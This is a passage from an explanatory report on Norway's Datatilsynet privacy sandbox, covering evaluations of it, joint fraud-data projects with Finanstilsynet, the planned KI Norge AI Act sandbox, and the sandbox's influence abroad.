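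Staff gave Stenstadvold and colleagues a similar account, saying that the whole authority knew much more about AI and felt more confident speaking publicly about systems such as ChatGPT. Many participants and DFØ's outside informants also thought that Datatilsynet had learned from the projects, and there is little reason to doubt it. But the consultants looked at internal effects only to a limited extent, and DFØ did not assess the professional content of Datatilsynet's decisions. Neither evaluation shows whether the new knowledge led to better inspections or rulings.

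Datatilsynet has acted on some of the criticism. It told DFØ that it tries to present findings from individual projects as generally as possible so that others can use them. Its new strategy calls for outward-looking work based on dialogue, and Coll described the sandbox's method as a model for how the authority wants to work. Datatilsynet later moved to continuous admission and faster reporting, which most directly addresses the complaint about slow exit reports. Organisations no longer have to wait for a deadline to apply, which may bring in more projects.

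## The permanent privacy sandbox and its influence on other regulators

Norway set up the sandbox as a two-year trial. In autumn 2022, the government proposed in its 2023 budget to fund it permanently and widen it to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general (quoted in Stenstadvold et al.). Projects no longer had to involve AI.

The government's stated reason was that the sandbox helps identify what technology can do within the privacy rules, and so encourages innovation that respects privacy. The quoted passage does not mention the fear of sanctions, which Chaffey had stressed in 2020.

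The proposal came before the first evaluation, at a time when Datatilsynet had published only a few exit reports.

One of the projects that followed had little to do with AI. Akershus University Hospital wanted to offer digital home monitoring to patients who cannot use digital tools themselves, and the project looked at powers of attorney as a solution. Datatilsynet lists the project's report under May 2025. AI remained a large part of the sandbox's work. In the annual report for 2025, Line Coll named AI in working life and in the health sector among the year's main sandbox themes, along with data sharing.

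### Five projects with the financial regulator

In November 2024 Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator, held a joint sandbox round, inviting banks to propose projects on sharing data to fight economic crime. Finanstilsynet already had its own sandbox for financial technology. According to its *Invitasjon til regulatorisk sandkasse* (2024), the rules are complex and firms see their requirements as partly conflicting. A bank advised by only one regulator may therefore still not know whether it can go ahead.

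Five applications came in, and the authorities accepted them all in February 2025. Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) lists the participants and their plans:

- DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika and the research institute Norsk Regnesentral would explore how to share information about economic crime, especially fraud.
- The company behind BankID, an electronic ID, would consider collecting and sharing more data from the businesses where people use it.
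- BN Bank and Skatteforsk, a tax research centre, would look for better uses of what banks already collect and report about economic crime.
- Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift would examine how insurers can obtain and share information to expose insurance fraud.
- Eika Gruppen and the consultancy KPMG would consider centralising more of the group's work against money laundering.

Coll described the sandbox as a flexible, informal meeting place. Coll said the authorities would discuss the law, while the banks were better at building technical solutions. The authorities also wanted to find out whether the law needed changing.

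The payment fraud project published its report in January 2026, after six working meetings with the regulators over eight months. Fraud losses rose by NOK 299 million, or 32 per cent, from 2023 to 2024, according to DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral's *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (2026). Banks share far less information than criminals do.

Norwegian banks have a duty of confidentiality. One exception lets them share information with other financial firms to combat serious crime, but only "in special cases" and under guidelines from the board. The participants considered this exception hard to use and concentrated instead on a provision that lets payment service providers exchange payment information when necessary to prevent, investigate or expose payment fraud.

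The guidance settled several doubts about that provision. The participants concluded that it covers romance and investment scams, in which the criminal tricks the customer into paying. They also found good reasons to include a bank's own assessment of how a fraud worked, although "payment information" does not obviously cover this. Overall, they thought the provision gave them considerable room to share data.

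They also concluded that they could rely on the GDPR's ground for public tasks, with the provision as their supplementary legal basis, or on its ground for legitimate interests, which weighs an organisation's needs against people's rights. The banks were in a better position than NAV had been because Parliament had already passed a provision written for almost exactly the use they planned.

Banks have much less room to share information with organisations outside the payment sector. They can generally give information to the police only when prosecutors order it or when the bank itself reports a crime. They also have little opportunity to warn telecoms operators about phone numbers that fraudsters use, although operators could then block calls and messages from those numbers.

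The Ministry of Finance has since consulted on amendments that would let banks share more information, including with the police and telecoms operators. The participants say their sandbox discussions were part of the reason. They had an interest in the change and may overstate their part, but Coll also wrote that the joint projects had produced concrete results for legislation. The link to new rules is more direct here than in NAV's case.

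The participants wrote this report themselves, based on guidance from the two regulators. In the trial years, Datatilsynet was mainly responsible for exit reports. The new arrangement should save Datatilsynet time, but other banks get the participants' reading of the law, which is less authoritative than the regulator's own.

The other projects had more mixed results. Eika Gruppen and KPMG's *Sandkasserapport* (2026) deals with sharing data between banks to combat money laundering, and Datatilsynet summarises its conclusion as "some, but limited" scope for this under current law. The insurers' project proposed a channel for the public to report suspected insurance fraud. Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift argues that this fraud makes insurance more expensive for everyone and can weaken trust in insurers.

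Datatilsynet counts four joint projects in its annual report, while Finanstilsynet counts five. Datatilsynet's list of exit reports also leaves out the one on banks' reporting, which BN Bank and Skatteforsk produced and which is on Finanstilsynet's website. It is unclear why the counts differ.

### A second sandbox in KI Norge

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to have at least one AI sandbox, and Norway plans to apply the same rules. On 27 June 2025 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (DFD) told Datatilsynet that KI Norge, a new unit of Digdir, would host the AI Act sandbox, although Datatilsynet already had several years' experience running one.

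DFD's letter, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), does not explain why the government preferred KI Norge. A likely reason is that the AI Act covers health and safety as well as privacy. DFD also wanted the sandbox to strengthen competitiveness and help Norwegian AI systems reach the market, goals outside a data protection authority's main task.

Datatilsynet still has a central role, as it is to take part in every project that uses personal data and supervise that part of the work. The third partner, the communications authority Nkom, will coordinate the authorities that check AI products on the market. DFD told the three agencies to plan the sandbox together, with Digdir in charge, and to submit a final proposal for its organisation by 14 November 2025.

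It also asked them to agree on who should give which kind of AI guidance. This was sensible, because a hospital with an AI project might otherwise have to ask three agencies which rules apply. The ministry later ordered a shared website for AI guidance in its instructions to Digdir, DFD's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026).

### How the two sandboxes differ

Datatilsynet's sandbox covers the GDPR and the other privacy laws the authority supervises, such as those on police and patient records. It accepts organisations that buy a finished system as well as those that develop one. KI Norge's sandbox mainly covers the AI Act, but it can also deal with other relevant law, including the GDPR. It is meant for providers that have not yet put their system on the market.

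The European Commission laid down detailed rules for AI Act sandboxes on 10 November 2026. According to the preamble, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, participants may test their systems in real-world conditions, and the authorities should preferably offer test facilities or point participants to them. Datatilsynet offers neither, so the new sandbox may satisfy some of the people who complained to DFØ that Datatilsynet's sandbox left too little room to experiment. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while large ones may have to cover the costs.

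The AI Act also gives sandbox participants stronger protection from fines. Datatilsynet says only that it does not intend to take corrective measures. Under the Act, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same applies to other EU law, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law has been actively involved and given guidance. A company in KI Norge's sandbox could therefore benefit from Datatilsynet's participation. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

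In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a set of slides from Digdir, Schultz lists an "exemption" from *gebyrer*, which can mean fees or fines, among the reasons to take part. Her quotation marks around "exemption" are justified, because the protection has conditions and does not make a breach lawful.

For public bodies, the most important difference may be the use of personal data. Datatilsynet's sandbox does not give participants a new legal basis, while the AI Act allows them to reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop and test certain systems in the public interest. Schultz mentions public health, security, climate, critical infrastructure and better public services. The conditions are strict, and participants may not use personal data if anonymised or synthetic data would be sufficient.

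This resembles the permission that NAV lacked for training its model. A similar project might solve that problem in KI Norge's sandbox if it met the conditions, but it would still need a legal basis to use the finished model outside the sandbox.

Neither Datatilsynet's sandbox nor those under the AI Act end with an approval. Under the Commission's rules, taking part does not create a presumption that a system complies with the Act, but the bodies that later check the system should take the exit report into account and, within reason, speed up their assessment. Datatilsynet's exit reports have no comparable formal role.

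### Where things stand in December 2026

Norway has no AI law in force yet. The government sent out a draft in summer 2025, received just under 150 responses and planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026. But in August the minister, Karianne Tung, told the news agency NTB that the government now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. The timing depends partly on negotiations over how to include the AI Act in the European Economic Area agreement, which links Norway to the EU's single market, according to *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026).

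The EU has since amended the Act. The amendments took effect there on 27 July 2026, and Norway began a public consultation on them on 30 October, according to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026). The consultation does not change any Norwegian rules.

KI Norge's sandbox does not appear to have opened. In June 2026, Kragh interviewed Hans Christian Holte, KI Norge's incoming head, about the tasks ahead (*DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*), and in August Estep described the sandbox as still being set up. Schultz's slides had given August 2026 as the EU's final deadline for such sandboxes, but the Commission's new rules set it at 2 August 2027. The Commission encourages countries to run pilots before formally appointing their authorities, so Norway may not need to wait for its law before trying out the method.

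Datatilsynet's own sandbox continues. The Commission's rules do not affect sandboxes for other laws, and DFD mentioned Datatilsynet's existing scheme when it assigned the new sandbox to KI Norge. In its annual report of March 2026, Datatilsynet called its sandbox an integrated part of its guidance work.

Staff shortages may threaten the scheme more than the law does. Complaints from private individuals rose from 902 in 2024 to 1,848 in 2025, partly because people now use AI to write them. Datatilsynet had 65 employees at the end of 2025, including part-time students. The authority has warned that it must set strict priorities because its tasks are growing but its resources are not. It will now also have to provide staff for projects in KI Norge's sandbox.

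### The British model and influence abroad

The best-documented influence is on Datatilsynet itself, which took much of its working method from Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO gives free support to organisations of all types and sizes that use personal data in innovative ways. When Stenstadvold and colleagues described this scheme in 2023, its priority areas were new technologies, biometrics and "exceptional innovations".

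The British sandbox was never limited to AI. Norway's sandbox started with a narrower scope, and its wider mandate in 2023 brought it closer to the British original. This similarity makes Norway's influence on other regulators hard to trace, because a regulator with a similar scheme may have learned from the ICO directly.

DFØ's informants in Denmark and Sweden, who worked in the same field and could judge the timing, said Datatilsynet had adopted the sandbox method early compared with other European data protection authorities. DFØ does not report that either country copied Norway. The Danish authority's director said the case against Meta over behavioural advertising, rather than the sandbox, had really put Norway on the map.

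Denmark and Sweden have since tried AI sandboxes too. The Danish data protection authority runs one with the country's digitalisation agency, and organisations apply through a joint form, *Ansøgningsskema til den regulatoriske sandkasse*. In Sweden, eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026) reports on a pilot. Norway's example may have encouraged them, but a simpler explanation is that the AI Act requires every EU country to set up a sandbox. It is unclear whether the French authority took anything from Norway.

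International organisations provide little more evidence of the sandbox's influence. The OECD lists the Norwegian scheme in its catalogue of AI policies, but a national contact point submitted the entry, *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025). The listing makes the scheme easier to find but is not an endorsement or a sign that others have adopted it. The entry also still describes a sandbox for AI, more than two years after the mandate changed.

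The Commission's rules share several features with the Norwegian scheme, such as a plan for each project, a focus on unclear law and exit reports that others can learn from. But their preamble does not credit Norway or any other country.

Regulators abroad could learn about the sandbox through Laumann's speaking engagements and her OECD profile. There is no known public record of what she advised them to do, or of her claiming that they had followed Norway's example. Any influence she had on them may have come through meetings that were not publicly documented.

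Norway has learned from Denmark about everyday guidance. Several of DFØ's informants preferred to use the Danish authority's published guidance because they wanted something more concrete than Datatilsynet's. Datatilsynet has also looked to Denmark while following up Project Kvist. The Danish director told DFØ that making guidance more practical had required a major change of culture, including new working methods and skills.
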